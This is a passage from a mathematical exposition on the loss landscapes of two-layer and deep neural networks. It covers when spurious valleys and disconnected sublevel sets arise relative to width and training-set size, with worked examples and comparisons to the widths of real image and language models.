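The proof writes the network's output as f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is the sum of the matrices aⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ. Rescaling makes every non-zero output weight equal to 1 or −1. Among 2n + 1 neurons, either one has a zero output weight or at least n + 1 have output weights of the same sign. In the second case, the weight vectors of that group lie in an n-dimensional space, so they are linearly dependent. Rotating these vectors among themselves leaves the sum of wⱼwⱼᵀ over the group unchanged, and a suitable rotation turns one of them into the zero vector. This frees a neuron without changing the loss. We can point it along an eigenvector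 of A, remove that direction from all the other neurons, and repeat with one dimension fewer.

After at most n rounds, n neurons represent A and at least n + 1 are idle. We give n idle neurons the eigenvectors of the best possible matrix A* as input weights. Then we fade the old output weights to zero while fading in the new ones. The network's matrix moves in a straight line from A to A*, and the loss never rises because it is convex in the matrix.

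At widths of n − 1 or less, some data produce spurious valleys for the quadratic activation. Neither result covers widths from n to 2n when n is at least 4. Venturi and colleagues expect a more careful proof to show that n neurons are enough.

### Data that trap a network

A small example shows how data can trap a ReLU network. The network has two input coordinates and two neurons without biases, and there are three samples. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have target 1, and the input (0, 1) has target −2. The loss is the mean of the three squared errors.

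The network with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1, 0) and a₁ = a₂ = 1 fits the first two samples with one neuron each. Its outputs on the three samples are 1, 1 and 0, and its loss is 4/3. ReLU neurons never output negative numbers, so a network whose output weights are all positive cannot produce a negative output. Any such network has an error of at least 2 on the third sample and a loss of at least 4/3. All nearby parameters also have positive output weights, so these parameters are a local minimum.

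To lower the loss further, an output weight must become negative, so it must first pass through zero. At that point only one neuron contributes. It cannot be active on both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the network outputs zero on at least one of these samples, and the loss is at least (1 + 4)/3.

| Stage | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (−1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor minimum, two neurons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/3 |
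| Lowest pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5/3 |
| Global minimum, two neurons | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1/3 |
| Global minimum, three neurons | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The poor minimum has depth 1/3. With a third neuron, the loss can reach 0 without first rising. We point the idle neuron at (0, 1) and lower its output weight from 0 to −2, and the loss falls steadily from 4/3 to 0. If the third neuron instead starts with all its weights at zero, the poor minimum becomes a saddle. According to *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (2025), several earlier studies found that embedding a local minimum of a narrow network in a wider one tends to produce saddles.

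Venturi and colleagues use the same mechanism to prove a general theorem for non-negative activations and squared error. If m is at most half the lower intrinsic dimension of the activation with n − 1 inputs, then for any M there are data for which some region of parameter space has a lowest loss at least M above the global minimum, and where every path from that region to a global minimum climbs to at least M above the region's lowest loss.

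For a ReLU network, the proof uses data with two kinds of input. In the first kind, the last coordinate is zero and the target is g(x), a sum of m neurons with positive output weights. In the second kind, only the last coordinate is non-zero and the target is −β·max(0, xₙ) for some positive β.

- A network whose output weights are all positive can fit the first kind perfectly but can do no better than output zero on the second kind. Call the resulting loss G.
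- A path to a lower loss must take some output weight through zero. At that point at most m − 1 neurons contribute, all with positive output weights. If their error on the first kind is at least ε, the loss there is at least G + ε.
- A network that gives up one neuron of g and uses it, with a negative output weight, for the second kind has a loss that does not depend on β.

Scaling up g makes ε at least M, and a large enough β then puts G at least M above the loss of the third kind of network. The poor minimum therefore has depth at least M.

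The proof needs a sum g of m neurons with positive output weights that m − 1 such neurons cannot match. Such a sum exists when m is at most half the lower dimension. Suppose instead that m − 1 such neurons could match every sum of m. By merging neurons repeatedly, they could match a sum of any length. Every function in the space is the difference of two such sums, so 2(m − 1) neurons could compute any function in the space. This contradicts the lower dimension being at least 2m.

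With two or more inputs, a sum of m ReLU neurons with different orientations has creases along m different lines or planes. A sum of m − 1 neurons has at most m − 1 creases, so it cannot represent the same function.

For most activations that are not polynomials, the lower dimension is infinite, so the theorem applies at every width. Venturi and colleagues give the ReLU, its smooth version softplus, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as examples. They state this corollary for two or more inputs, but for ReLU neurons without biases their theorem needs at least three. With two inputs, the construction leaves one input for g, where the lower dimension is 2, so the theorem covers only a single neuron. The theorem does not cover tanh, which takes negative values.

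| Activation | Lower dimension | Upper dimension | Widths without valleys for any data | Widths with valleys for some data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z (linear) | 1 | n | all | none |
| z² | n | n(n + 1)/2 | 2n + 1 or more | n − 1 or less |
| ReLU, with n ≥ 3 | infinite | infinite | none | all |

The first row comes from a separate theorem about linear networks. All rows assume squared error, and the second also assumes a single output.

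### Choosing the width before or after the data

N neurons rule out spurious valleys on any N samples, yet for every width some data set creates them. These results are compatible because in the first we choose the width after seeing the data, and in the second we choose the data after fixing the width. By the first result, any data that trap a network of width m must contain more than m distinct inputs. The three samples above trap two neurons, but trapping three takes at least four distinct inputs.

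The negative result still matters when the training set is fixed before the width is chosen, as it usually is in practice. A width of N grows with the data, and the negative result shows that no fixed width is safe for all data sets. It also applies to the loss over the whole data distribution, which training is ultimately meant to lower. If the inputs are continuous, no finite ReLU network has as many neurons as there are possible inputs.

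The theorem can allow any number M because once some data produce a valley of positive depth, rescaling the targets produces one of any depth. Multiplying all the targets and all the output weights by a constant c multiplies every error by c and every loss by c². In the three-sample example, targets of 10, 10 and −20 raise the depth from 1/3 to about 33 without changing the shape of the landscape.

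### Two neurons that cannot swap

Freeman and Bruna give an earlier counterexample for a ReLU network with two hidden neurons. The inputs are points in the plane drawn from two Gaussian clusters. The target is the input's offset from the centre of its cluster, with a sign that depends on the cluster. One parameter setting has a neuron for each of two dividing lines, and another swaps the two neurons. According to Freeman and Bruna, both settings reach arbitrarily small loss as the clusters tighten. Any path between the two settings passes through a point where the 2 × 2 matrix of input weights has rank 1, and they report a loss of at least ½ there.

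The reasoning about rank is right, by the same determinant argument as in the two-sample example. But the value ½ cannot hold for the target as defined. The offsets shrink along with the clusters, so a network that outputs zero everywhere also has a small loss. Lowering the output weights to zero, swapping the input weights and raising the output weights again would then increase the loss very little.

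The obstruction is real if the size of the target stays fixed. Suppose the two inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables and the target is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). Two neurons fit this target perfectly, and either neuron can fit either term. Any path that swaps the neurons passes through a point where the determinant is zero. At that point, both neurons respond to the same combination u·x of the inputs, so the network's output depends only on u·x. The best such function, with u along the diagonal, has a mean squared error of about 0.10. The barrier is therefore at least about 0.10, compared with an error of 0.68 for the best constant prediction.

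This kind of example shows that sublevel sets can be disconnected, but it doesn't show spurious valleys, because both ends of the path are global minima. To get a poor minimum, Freeman and Bruna propose mixing in some data from a second target network, so that two separate solutions have different losses. They conjecture that both remain local minima and construct one case numerically.

### Strict minima with N − 1 neurons

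Non-global local minima in ReLU networks are never strict, because neurons can be rescaled without changing the loss. Li and colleagues show that they can be strict with other activations. For any N distinct input numbers, they construct targets and a two-layer network with N − 1 neurons whose loss has a strict local minimum that is not global. A later version of the paper extends this to every width below N, provided the inputs are also non-zero.

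The construction chooses the weights first and the activation and targets afterwards. The N − 1 neurons' output lists span a hyperplane in the N-dimensional space of possible outputs. Li and colleagues choose the slope and curvature of the activation at finitely many points so that any small change to any neuron's input weight moves its list off the hyperplane, always to the same side. The output weights are all positive, so the network's outputs also move to that side. The target goes on the opposite side, placed so that the current outputs are the closest point to it on the hyperplane. Small changes to the output weights alone then move the outputs along the hyperplane, away from this closest point, and all other small changes move them off the hyperplane on the side away from the target, so the loss rises in both cases.

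The point remains a strict minimum when the target moves further out along the same perpendicular. If the target is far enough away, the minimum is also poor, because a network with a negative output weight can reach the target's side of the hyperplane.

Li and colleagues also apply this recipe to Swish, a common activation defined by σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They fit a single neuron a·σ(wx) to three samples with inputs 0.1, 2 and 3 and targets of about −99.95, −1.18 and 6.51. The point w = a = 1 is a strict local minimum with a sum of squared errors of about 10,022. At w ≈ −12.8 and a ≈ 359, the sum is only about 44, because the neuron fits the first sample almost exactly and outputs nearly zero on the other two.

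The width at which the last bounded basin disappears depends on the activation:

- For softplus and other smooth activations whose value, slope and curvature at zero are all non-zero, a single neuron can have a poor basin on three or more samples. The last basins disappear at some width between 2 and N.
- For piecewise linear activations that are flat and equal to zero around the origin, such as max(0, z − 1), poor basins exist for some data at widths up to (N − 1)/2.
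- For the ReLU, there are no basins at any width, because rescaling a neuron extends every trough to infinity.

Narrow ReLU networks can still have traps, like the one of depth 1/3 in the three-sample example, so depth is the more reliable criterion.

### How many samples it takes

The theorem about N neurons guarantees a downhill path whenever the number of samples is at most the width. In *Bounds on Over-Parameterization for Guaranteed Existence of Descent Paths* (2020), Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Golestani prove that this guarantee fails in ReLU networks with squared error for some training sets of size N ≥ m + 2n − 2. These training sets produce poor local minima around which the loss increases in every direction, so from some starting points no downhill path leads to a global minimum.

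If both layers are trainable, rescaling a neuron keeps the loss constant, so "every direction" can only mean every direction that changes the neurons' contributions to the output.

For a network with 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, downhill paths always exist with up to 1,000 samples but may not exist with 2,566 or more. The gap between the two bounds is 2n − 2 samples, where n is the number of inputs, so it does not grow with the width. The bounds nearly coincide for a very wide network with few inputs, which is why Sharifnassab and colleagues call their characterisation "somewhat sharp".

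Other kinds of traps can appear with fewer samples. The example above has two neurons and two inputs. Their condition requires four samples in this case, but three are enough to create a valley of positive depth. The example's poor minimum lies on a plateau, because tilting w₁ slightly away from the third sample doesn't change any of the outputs.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

All these negative results use targets, and sometimes inputs or an activation, chosen to create a spurious valley. They prove that any theorem excluding spurious valleys for ReLU networks below width N must assume something about the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only a small class of problems, but argue that one class of counterexamples is enough to show that narrow and wide networks can differ.

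The constructions don't establish how common valleys are on ordinary data or how often training would end up in one. Venturi and colleagues note that their poor region has positive volume, so a random start can land in it. But every output weight in that region is positive. If each output weight independently starts positive or negative with equal probability, all m start positive with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is 1/4 for two neurons and about one in a million for 20. A random start can therefore be very unlikely to land in a valley, however deep the valley is. This doesn't estimate the overall risk of getting trapped, because other valleys may exist for the same data. Venturi and colleagues also prove that, for general data and randomly chosen input weights, a downhill path usually reaches a low loss, which gets lower as the width grows.

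Poor local minima can also occur without contrived data. Safran and Shamir's *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) studies Gaussian inputs whose targets come from a ReLU network with k neurons and orthonormal weight vectors. A trained network of the same size can fit these targets perfectly, but a computer-assisted proof shows that its loss can still have poor local minima for every k from 6 to 20, even with arbitrarily many inputs. In the paper's experiments, training ended in such minima quite often, and more often for larger k. Adding a few neurons beyond k made them far rarer, even though the inputs are continuous, so no finite width reaches the number of possible inputs.

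Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) prove in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* that the loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinitely many poor local minima for almost all practical data sets. This is compatible with the theorem that rules out spurious valleys, because each of these minima has depth zero when the width is at least N.

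Freeman and Bruna looked for traps by training pairs of networks to the same loss and searching for a path between them along which the loss stays below that level. They tried polynomial regression, two image classification tasks and next-word prediction. They found a path in every case except the counterexample they had built.

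## Deep networks with one layer as wide as the training set

The proof for two-layer networks ends by moving the output weights in a straight line, which cannot raise the loss because the outputs depend linearly on those weights. A deep network has more nonlinear layers between the wide layer and the output, so moving the weights in a straight line can raise the loss. In *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, Nguyen (2019) avoids this problem by moving the network's outputs in a straight line and calculating weights that produce them.

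The theorems cover fully connected networks of any depth with a bias on every neuron. If any hidden layer has at least N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, the loss has no bad valleys. If the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, every sublevel set is connected.

### What the theorems assume

- The loss is a convex function of the network's outputs. Squared error qualifies, and so does cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.
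- The N inputs are all different.
- The activation is strictly monotonic and takes every real value. The ReLU fails on both counts. The Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero, satisfies the condition.
- The activation is not a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. Every continuous piecewise linear activation with at least two pieces meets this condition. The linear activation does not, because z = 2(z − 1) − (z − 2).
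- After the wide layer, each layer is strictly narrower than the one before it, down to the output layer.

Nguyen's "bad local valley" differs slightly from a spurious valley. It is a connected component of a strict sublevel set on which the loss cannot get arbitrarily close to the lowest value that any outputs could give. This definition allows for cross-entropy, which approaches zero but never reaches it as a network that classifies every sample correctly scales up its outputs. The loss then has no global minimum for a valley to contain, so every valley would count as spurious.

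### Running the network backwards

The core of the proof is a special case in which the N inputs are linearly independent, so no input is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many input dimensions as samples. In this case, Nguyen proves that every sublevel set is connected if the widths decrease from the first hidden layer to the output, even if no layer is wide.

Take a network with two hidden layers (deeper ones work in the same way). Let X be the matrix of inputs, with a row for each sample, and let F₁ and F₂ hold the outputs of the two hidden layers, with a row for each sample and a column for each neuron. The network computes

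F₁ = σ(XW₁ + b₁),  F₂ = σ(F₁W₂ + b₂),  F₃ = F₂W₃ + b₃

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices, each bias adds the same number to a whole column, and F₃ holds the network's outputs on all samples.

If W₂ and W₃ have full rank, these equations can be solved backwards for any wanted outputs A:

F₂ = (A − b₃)W₃⁺,  F₁ = (σ⁻¹(F₂) − b₂)W₂⁺,  XW₁ + b₁ = σ⁻¹(F₁)

Here W₃⁺ is a matrix for which W₃⁺W₃ is the identity. It exists because W₃ has full rank and more rows than columns. W₂⁺ is defined in the same way and exists for the same reason. The activation has an inverse because it is strictly monotonic and takes every real value. The last equation has a solution because the inputs are linearly independent, so suitable weights can give a neuron any list of totals. This gives a formula for the first layer's weights, which vary continuously with A and the later weights.

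We can illustrate the calculation with a network that has one hidden layer of two neurons and no biases. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output weights are 1 and −1, and the activation is a Leaky ReLU with slope ½ for negative numbers. We want the outputs to be −4 and 6.

| | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted output of the network | −4 | 6 |
| Output of neuron 1 (half the wanted output) | −2 | 3 |
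| Output of neuron 2 (minus half the wanted output) | 2 | −3 |
| Total of neuron 1 before the activation | −4 | 3 |
| Total of neuron 2 before the activation | 2 | −6 |

With these inputs, a neuron's totals equal its input weights, so neuron 1 must have weights (−4, 3) and neuron 2 must have weights (2, −6). If the desired outputs change gradually, so do the weights.

### A path between any two points

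Let P and Q be two points in the same sublevel set. Four moves connect them without leaving it.

The later weight matrices must first have full rank. Each row of W₂ holds the outgoing weights of one first-layer neuron, so if W₂ lacks full rank, some neurons' outgoing weights are linear combinations of the others'. We gradually reduce the outputs of these redundant neurons to zero on every sample, while adding matching multiples of them to the outputs of the remaining neurons. This keeps the second layer's inputs constant, and therefore the loss. The redundant neurons' outgoing weights now have no effect, so we can change them until W₂ has full rank. Once it does, the same procedure works for W₃, and the backward formula gives the first-layer weights that change F₂ as required.

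Next, P and Q each move to the first-layer weights that the formula gives for their current outputs. Nguyen shows that, for fixed later weights of full rank, all first-layer weights that produce the same outputs form a connected set, so this move also keeps the loss constant.

The third move changes the later weights of P into those of Q. The matrices W₂ and W₃ change gradually while keeping full rank, and the first layer changes with them, according to the formula, so that the outputs of P stay fixed. This step requires strictly decreasing widths because full-rank square matrices split into two disconnected parts, with positive and negative determinants, whereas full-rank matrices of any other shape form a connected set. The same split gives the loss (vw − 1)² disconnected sublevel sets, since v is a 1 × 1 matrix.

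P and Q now differ only in their first layers. We choose target outputs whose loss is no higher than the loss at P or Q. We then move the outputs of both points in a straight line to the target, using the formula to find the first-layer weights. The loss is convex in the outputs, so it never rises above its starting value on either line. Both points end with the same outputs and the same later weights, so the formula gives them the same first layer and the two paths meet.

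The target's loss can be arbitrarily close to the lowest conceivable value, so such a network can fit its data even if all its layers are narrow. However, the special case requires at least as many inputs as training samples, so with 784 inputs it covers at most 784 training images.

### How a wide layer makes samples independent

A layer with at least N neurons removes this limit because it can give the rest of the network linearly independent inputs.

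The samples must still be distinct when they reach the wide layer. For almost all weights they are, even if an earlier layer has only one neuron. Different inputs then have different weighted sums, and a strictly monotonic activation keeps those sums distinct. ReLU can merge samples because it maps all negative sums to zero.

Suppose a neuron in the wide layer has a different total on each of the N samples. Changing its bias shifts all of these totals by the same amount, and each bias gives a list of N outputs. Nguyen proves that the lists for all possible biases span N-dimensional space. If they did not, some fixed weights, not all zero, would make the weighted sum of every list zero. The activation would then be a combination of shifted copies of itself, which the fourth assumption excludes.

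For example, let the totals be 1, 2 and 3 with a bias of zero. Biases of 0, −1 and −2 give these outputs:

| Bias | Linear activation | Leaky ReLU with slope ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| −2 | −1, 0, 1 | −½, 0, 1 |

In the linear column, the middle list is the average of the other two, so the three lists span only two dimensions. The bend in the Leaky ReLU makes its three lists linearly independent.

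The rest of the argument follows the two-layer proof, except that adjusting the idle neurons' biases is enough to bring the output lists to full rank. The part of the network after the wide layer then has N linearly independent inputs and shrinking widths, so the special case applies.

When the wide layer is the first hidden layer, the loss stays constant until the outputs start to move towards a better target, so it never rises. When the wide layer comes later, some starting points first need a small parameter change to separate samples that an earlier layer maps to the same output. This change may raise the loss, but we can make the increase as small as we like. In both cases every poor local minimum has depth zero.

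### One spare neuron connects the sublevel sets

To connect all sublevel sets, the proof also has to match the first layers of P and Q. This is easy with 2N neurons, because N of them can produce the network's output while the other N take on new weights. In the 2021 note, Nguyen lowers the requirement to N + 1 under the same assumptions by replacing the neurons one at a time.

First make the output lists span all N dimensions at both points, and number the neurons so that the first N lists at Q are independent. Then go through the first layer of P in order. For the neuron in position k:

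1. Find a neuron j, in position k or later, whose output list is a weighted sum of the lists before it. Shift its load onto those earlier neurons, so that j becomes idle.
2. Give j the same input weights as neuron k, and shift the load of k onto j.
3. Neuron k is now idle, so move its input weights to the values that neuron k has at Q.

None of these moves changes the loss. A suitable neuron j always exists, because N + 1 lists of N numbers cannot all be independent, and the neurons already matched to Q are independent until N of them are in place. At the end, P and Q have the same first layer, and their remaining weights can be connected as in the special case.

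The example with three neurons and two samples used these moves to swap the neurons' roles. In a two-layer network, the last stage requires only that the loss is convex in the output weights, so the activation need not be strictly monotonic, and N + 1 ReLU neurons with biases are enough.

### When N neurons leave the minima disconnected

Nguyen also proves that N neurons can be too few for the set of global minima to be connected. In a two-layer network with m ≤ N hidden neurons and no bias on the outputs, this set is disconnected if the network can fit the data perfectly and some m samples have linearly independent target vectors.

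The smallest case has two neurons, two samples and two outputs, with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). In every perfect solution, the matrix of hidden outputs times the matrix of output weights equals the identity, so the hidden matrix is invertible. As in the earlier two-sample example, any path that swaps the neurons passes through a point where the hidden matrix has determinant zero. The network's output matrix then has rank at most one, so its total squared error is at least 1 and the mean over the two samples is at least ½. The loss can stay at or below ½ along a path that fits only one sample while the neurons exchange roles, so the barrier is exactly ½. This barrier separates two global minima, and poor minima still have depth zero at this width.

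The condition on the targets is restrictive because m samples can have independent target vectors only if there are at least m outputs. A failure at width N therefore requires at least N outputs, and a classifier with 1,000 classes and a million training images has far fewer. For such data, the theorem can apply only to hidden layers of up to 1,000 neurons, and a width smaller than N + 1 may be enough to connect the sublevel sets.

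Biases also affect whether minima are connected. An output bias acts like an extra neuron that always outputs 1. In the example with two outputs, it would let a single hidden neuron fit both samples, leaving the other free to swap. The earlier example with inputs 1 and −1 had disconnected minima at width two with a single output, but its neurons had no biases. With biases, one of the two neurons can gradually take over fitting both samples while the loss stays at zero, and the neurons can then swap without raising the loss.

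### Any continuous activation, with a weaker conclusion

Li and colleagues prove that the loss has no poor basin if the last hidden layer has at least N neurons, where they take a basin to be a closed and bounded region. Their theorem applies to every continuous activation and places no condition on the other layers. It requires the loss to be convex in the outputs, and there must be at least one coordinate in which no two inputs are equal.

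The proof begins with smooth activations that equal their own power series and have non-zero derivatives of every order up to N at zero. For almost all weights, the last hidden layer then has linearly independent output lists. This implies Property PT, which says that after an arbitrarily small change to any starting point, there is a path of strictly decreasing loss to a global minimum. Every poor minimum therefore has depth zero.

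They name the sigmoid and softplus as examples, but the sigmoid's second derivative and softplus's third derivative are both zero at the origin. A bias fixes this by letting the argument start from a point where none of the derivatives is zero.

Li and colleagues extend the result to activations such as the ReLU by approximating them with increasingly close smooth ones. If the limiting loss had a poor basin, its rim would be higher than its floor by some fixed amount, so a close enough approximation would also have a poor basin, which the result for smooth activations rules out. This argument works only inside bounded regions, where the approximation is uniformly good. Property PT may be lost in the limit.

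A network can meet the theorem's conditions and still have a poor local minimum. One example uses the same samples as before, x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target 2, and a network without biases that has one ReLU neuron, then a layer of two ReLU neurons, then the output. The last hidden layer has N = 2 neurons, so the theorem applies. But the first neuron outputs max(0, wx), which is never negative, so the later layers can only multiply it by some constant C. The network therefore computes C·max(0, wx), like the single neuron in the worked example, and has a poor minimum with loss 2 and depth 0.5. The theorem still holds because the valley around that minimum extends to infinity.

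Li and colleagues also prove a version for a wide layer earlier in the network. It requires that the widths never increase after the wide layer and that the later activations are monotonic. These conditions are looser than Nguyen's, since they allow equal widths and the ReLU, but the conclusion is again only that there are no poor basins. Even this can fail when the wide layer has fewer than N neurons, as their construction with N − 1 neurons showed.

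Nguyen's 2019 paper proves that a ReLU network has no bad valleys if every hidden layer has at least N neurons, and that every sublevel set is connected if every hidden layer has at least 2N. Nguyen takes the stricter width condition for the ReLU as a hint that the Leaky ReLU leads to an easier landscape. The theorems give only sufficient conditions, though, so the difference may come partly from the method of proof.

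### Connecting hidden neurons directly to the output

The N neurons can also be spread across several layers. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *On the Loss Landscape of a Class of Deep Neural Networks*, connect any N hidden neurons, from any layers, directly to the outputs, each with its own weights. With cross-entropy loss and smooth, strictly increasing activations such as the sigmoid or softplus, the loss then has no bad local valleys. Softplus also requires an extra condition on the connections.

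The proof uses the N × N matrix of the wide layer's outputs on the N training samples. Its determinant is an analytic function of the hidden weights and is nonzero for at least one setting of them. An analytic function that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of zero volume, so the matrix is invertible for almost all hidden weights. From any point where it is invertible, moving the output weights along a straight line brings the loss as close to zero as we like.

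| Source | Wide part | Other layers | Activation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, 2019 | any hidden layer, N | strictly narrower after it | Leaky ReLU and similar | no bad valleys |
| Nguyen, 2019 | first hidden layer, 2N | strictly narrower after the second layer | Leaky ReLU and similar | connected sublevel sets |
| Nguyen, 2021 | first hidden layer, N + 1 | strictly narrower after the second layer | Leaky ReLU and similar | connected sublevel sets |
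| Nguyen, 2019 | every hidden layer, N or 2N | none | also ReLU | no bad valleys (N), connected sublevel sets (2N) |
| Li and colleagues | last hidden layer, N | any widths | any continuous | no poor basins |
| Li and colleagues | any hidden layer, N | no wider after it | continuous, and monotonic after the wide layer | no poor basins |
| Nguyen and colleagues | N neurons linked to the output | any widths | sigmoid, softplus | no bad valleys |

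Nguyen and colleagues tested the extra connections on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They connected 50,000 randomly chosen neurons to the output of standard convolutional networks, which added 500,000 weights. They trained each modified network in two ways, either adjusting all the weights by SGD or fitting only the output weights and keeping the hidden weights at their random starting values. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

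| Network and activation | Original | Extra connections, all weights trained | Extra connections, only output weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, sigmoid | 10 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| VGG13, sigmoid | 10 | 70.2 | 61.5 |
| VGG16, sigmoid | 10 | 70.6 | 61.6 |
| DenseNet121, sigmoid | 86.4 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| VGG11, softplus | 78.9 | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| VGG13, softplus | 80.8 | 81.9 | 61.4 |
| VGG16, softplus | 81.3 | 81.9 | 61.5 |
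| DenseNet121, softplus | 89.3 | 86.8 | 55.4 |

The three original VGG networks with sigmoid activations learned nothing, and their 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. Every other network in the table fitted all of its training images. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the sigmoid networks' improvement to the better landscape. The theorem is consistent with that explanation, but a simpler one is also possible. Gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through many sigmoid layers, and the new connections give them a direct route to the lower layers. The failure of the original networks therefore does not show that they have bad valleys.

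The softplus networks fitted the training images without the extra connections, so the condition is not necessary for successful training. The theorem's route to zero loss, fitting only the output weights, always works on the training set, but the resulting networks classify new images much less well (last column).

### The width of real networks

Li and colleagues describe their setting with one wide layer as close to practice. They cite ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images, and two image classifiers whose widest layers have more neurons than that, VGG with 3 million and Inception with 1.3 million. These figures match a table of eight architectures in Nguyen and Hein's *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (2017). The table lists the other architectures below 1.2 million, although SqueezeNet comes close with 1.18 million. ResNet, which replaced VGG in much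 later work, is listed at about 800,000. All the widths in the table are lower bounds.

The comparison makes the theorems look more widely applicable than they are, because VGG and Inception are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in the image, and the table counts a separate neuron for each filter at each position. In one experiment on 28 × 28 images, Nguyen and Hein needed only 89 filters to get more than 60,000 neurons, since each filter applies at 26 × 26 positions. The proofs for fully connected networks free one neuron and change its weights while the other neurons' weights stay fixed. In a convolutional layer, this would change every neuron that uses the same filter. A fully connected layer of 1.2 million neurons on colour images of 224 × 224 pixels would need about 180 billion weights.

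Nguyen and Hein prove that in convolutional networks, if a fully connected layer follows the wide layer, then under further conditions almost every stationary point is a global minimum with zero training error. In VGG, however, the layer with 3 million neurons is the first, and the fully connected layers come at the end. Randomly cropping or flipping the images during training also adds distinct inputs, which raises N.

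The theorems can apply to practical networks on small data sets. For 60,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, a fully connected first layer with N + 1 neurons has about 47 million weights and biases, few enough to train easily on current hardware.

Language models are far outside the range of results that require a layer as wide as the training set. They learn to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. Each prediction is a training sample, so the number of samples N is roughly the number of training tokens. The widest layers are usually in the feed-forward blocks, which are small two-layer networks that process each token position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block is made up of many smaller networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few.

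*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion, each pretrained on about 10.5 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, one of which was pretrained on 5.03 trillion tokens. The widest ordinary feed-forward layer in that family has 26,624 neurons, and the largest mixture-of-experts layer has 192 experts and one shared network, each with 1,792 neurons.

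| Network | Neurons in the widest layer | Training samples | Samples per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG on ImageNet | 3 million | 1.2 million | 0.4 |
| ResNet on ImageNet | 800,000 | 1.2 million | 1.5 |
| LLM-jp-4, 8 billion parameters | 14,336 | 10.5 trillion | 730 million |
| LLM-jp-4, mixture of experts | 122,880 | 10.5 trillion | 85 million |
| K2-Horizon, widest layer and 5.03 trillion tokens | 345,856 | 5.03 trillion | 15 million |

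The last two widths count all the experts, although each token uses only eight of them plus any shared network. Even if each whole sequence counted as one sample, the samples would still far outnumber the neurons in the widest layer. At K2-Horizon's pretraining length of 8,192 tokens, 5.03 trillion tokens make about 614 million sequences, or nearly 1,800 for each of those neurons.

The version with direct connections to the output counts neurons from all layers, but the smaller LLM-jp-4 model still has too few. Every neuron has at least one parameter of its own, so the model has fewer than 8 billion neurons for its 10.5 trillion tokens. A single layer of width N on top of its 4,096-dimensional internal representation would need about 43 quadrillion weights, more than five million times the model's parameter count.

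The architecture does not fit the theorems' assumptions either. The feed-forward layers widen and narrow again in every block, and the final layer has one output per vocabulary token, which usually makes it much wider than the representation it receives. The theorems also assume a continuous loss, but in a mixture-of-experts model a small change in the weights can send a token to a different expert and make the loss jump.

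The theorems therefore cannot explain why language models train well. They also don't imply that these models have bad valleys, since a width of N is sufficient but not necessary. Even where the condition holds, the theorems guarantee only that a path exists, and Nguyen warns that gradient descent may still fail to find it. Proofs that gradient descent itself converges require much wider networks. Li and colleagues mention one that requires on the order of N¹⁰ neurons.

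Nguyen's 2019 paper leaves open whether extra depth alone can remove the bad valleys or connect the sublevel sets in networks of realistic width, where every hidden layer has far fewer than N neurons.

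## Networks narrower than the training set

Venturi and colleagues show by construction that some datasets can create deep valleys when a ReLU network has fewer neurons than training samples. For a fixed dataset, we can still ask how high the barriers are and how quickly they fall as the network grows.

### Making room by compressing the network

Freeman and Bruna answer this for two-layer ReLU networks with squared error and a penalty κ(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|) on the output weights. Each neuron's input weight vector has length at most 1, because otherwise one could avoid the penalty by lengthening the input weights and shrinking the output weight.

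Their Theorem 2.4 takes any two points A and B with loss at most λ and gives a path between them that passes through a good small network. Let e(l) be the lowest loss that l neurons can reach. In its simplest form, the path from A has four steps:

1. Keep the input weights fixed and move the output weights in a straight line to their best values.
2. Move the output weights in a straight line to the best setting that uses at most m − l of the neurons, which leaves l neurons idle.
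3. Give the idle neurons the input weights of the best l-neuron network. The loss does not change.
4. Move the output weights in a straight line from the compressed network to the small one.

The same steps from B lead to the same small network, and joining the two halves gives the path. Since the loss is convex in the output weights, its value on a straight segment where only those weights change never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. The highest loss on the path is therefore at most the largest of λ, e(l) and the losses of A and B after compression.

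The theorem also allows the surviving neurons to rotate by up to an angle α in the second step. This can improve the compressed network, but it adds a term roughly proportional to α to the bound. We can choose l and α to minimize the bound.

If some small network has loss below λ, compression is the only step that can raise the loss above λ. This also limits the depth of poor minima. If A is a poor minimum with loss λ and e(l) is below λ, the first half of the path from A already ends at a lower loss, so the depth of A is at most the amount by which compression raises the loss.

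### Why compression gets cheaper with width

Two neurons that point in nearly the same direction are almost interchangeable. Suppose their input weight vectors have length 1 and lie 0.1 apart, and their output weights are 0.5 and 0.3. We can change the first output weight to 0.8 and the second to 0. This changes the network's output by at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 on any input of length 1, and the penalty does not rise.

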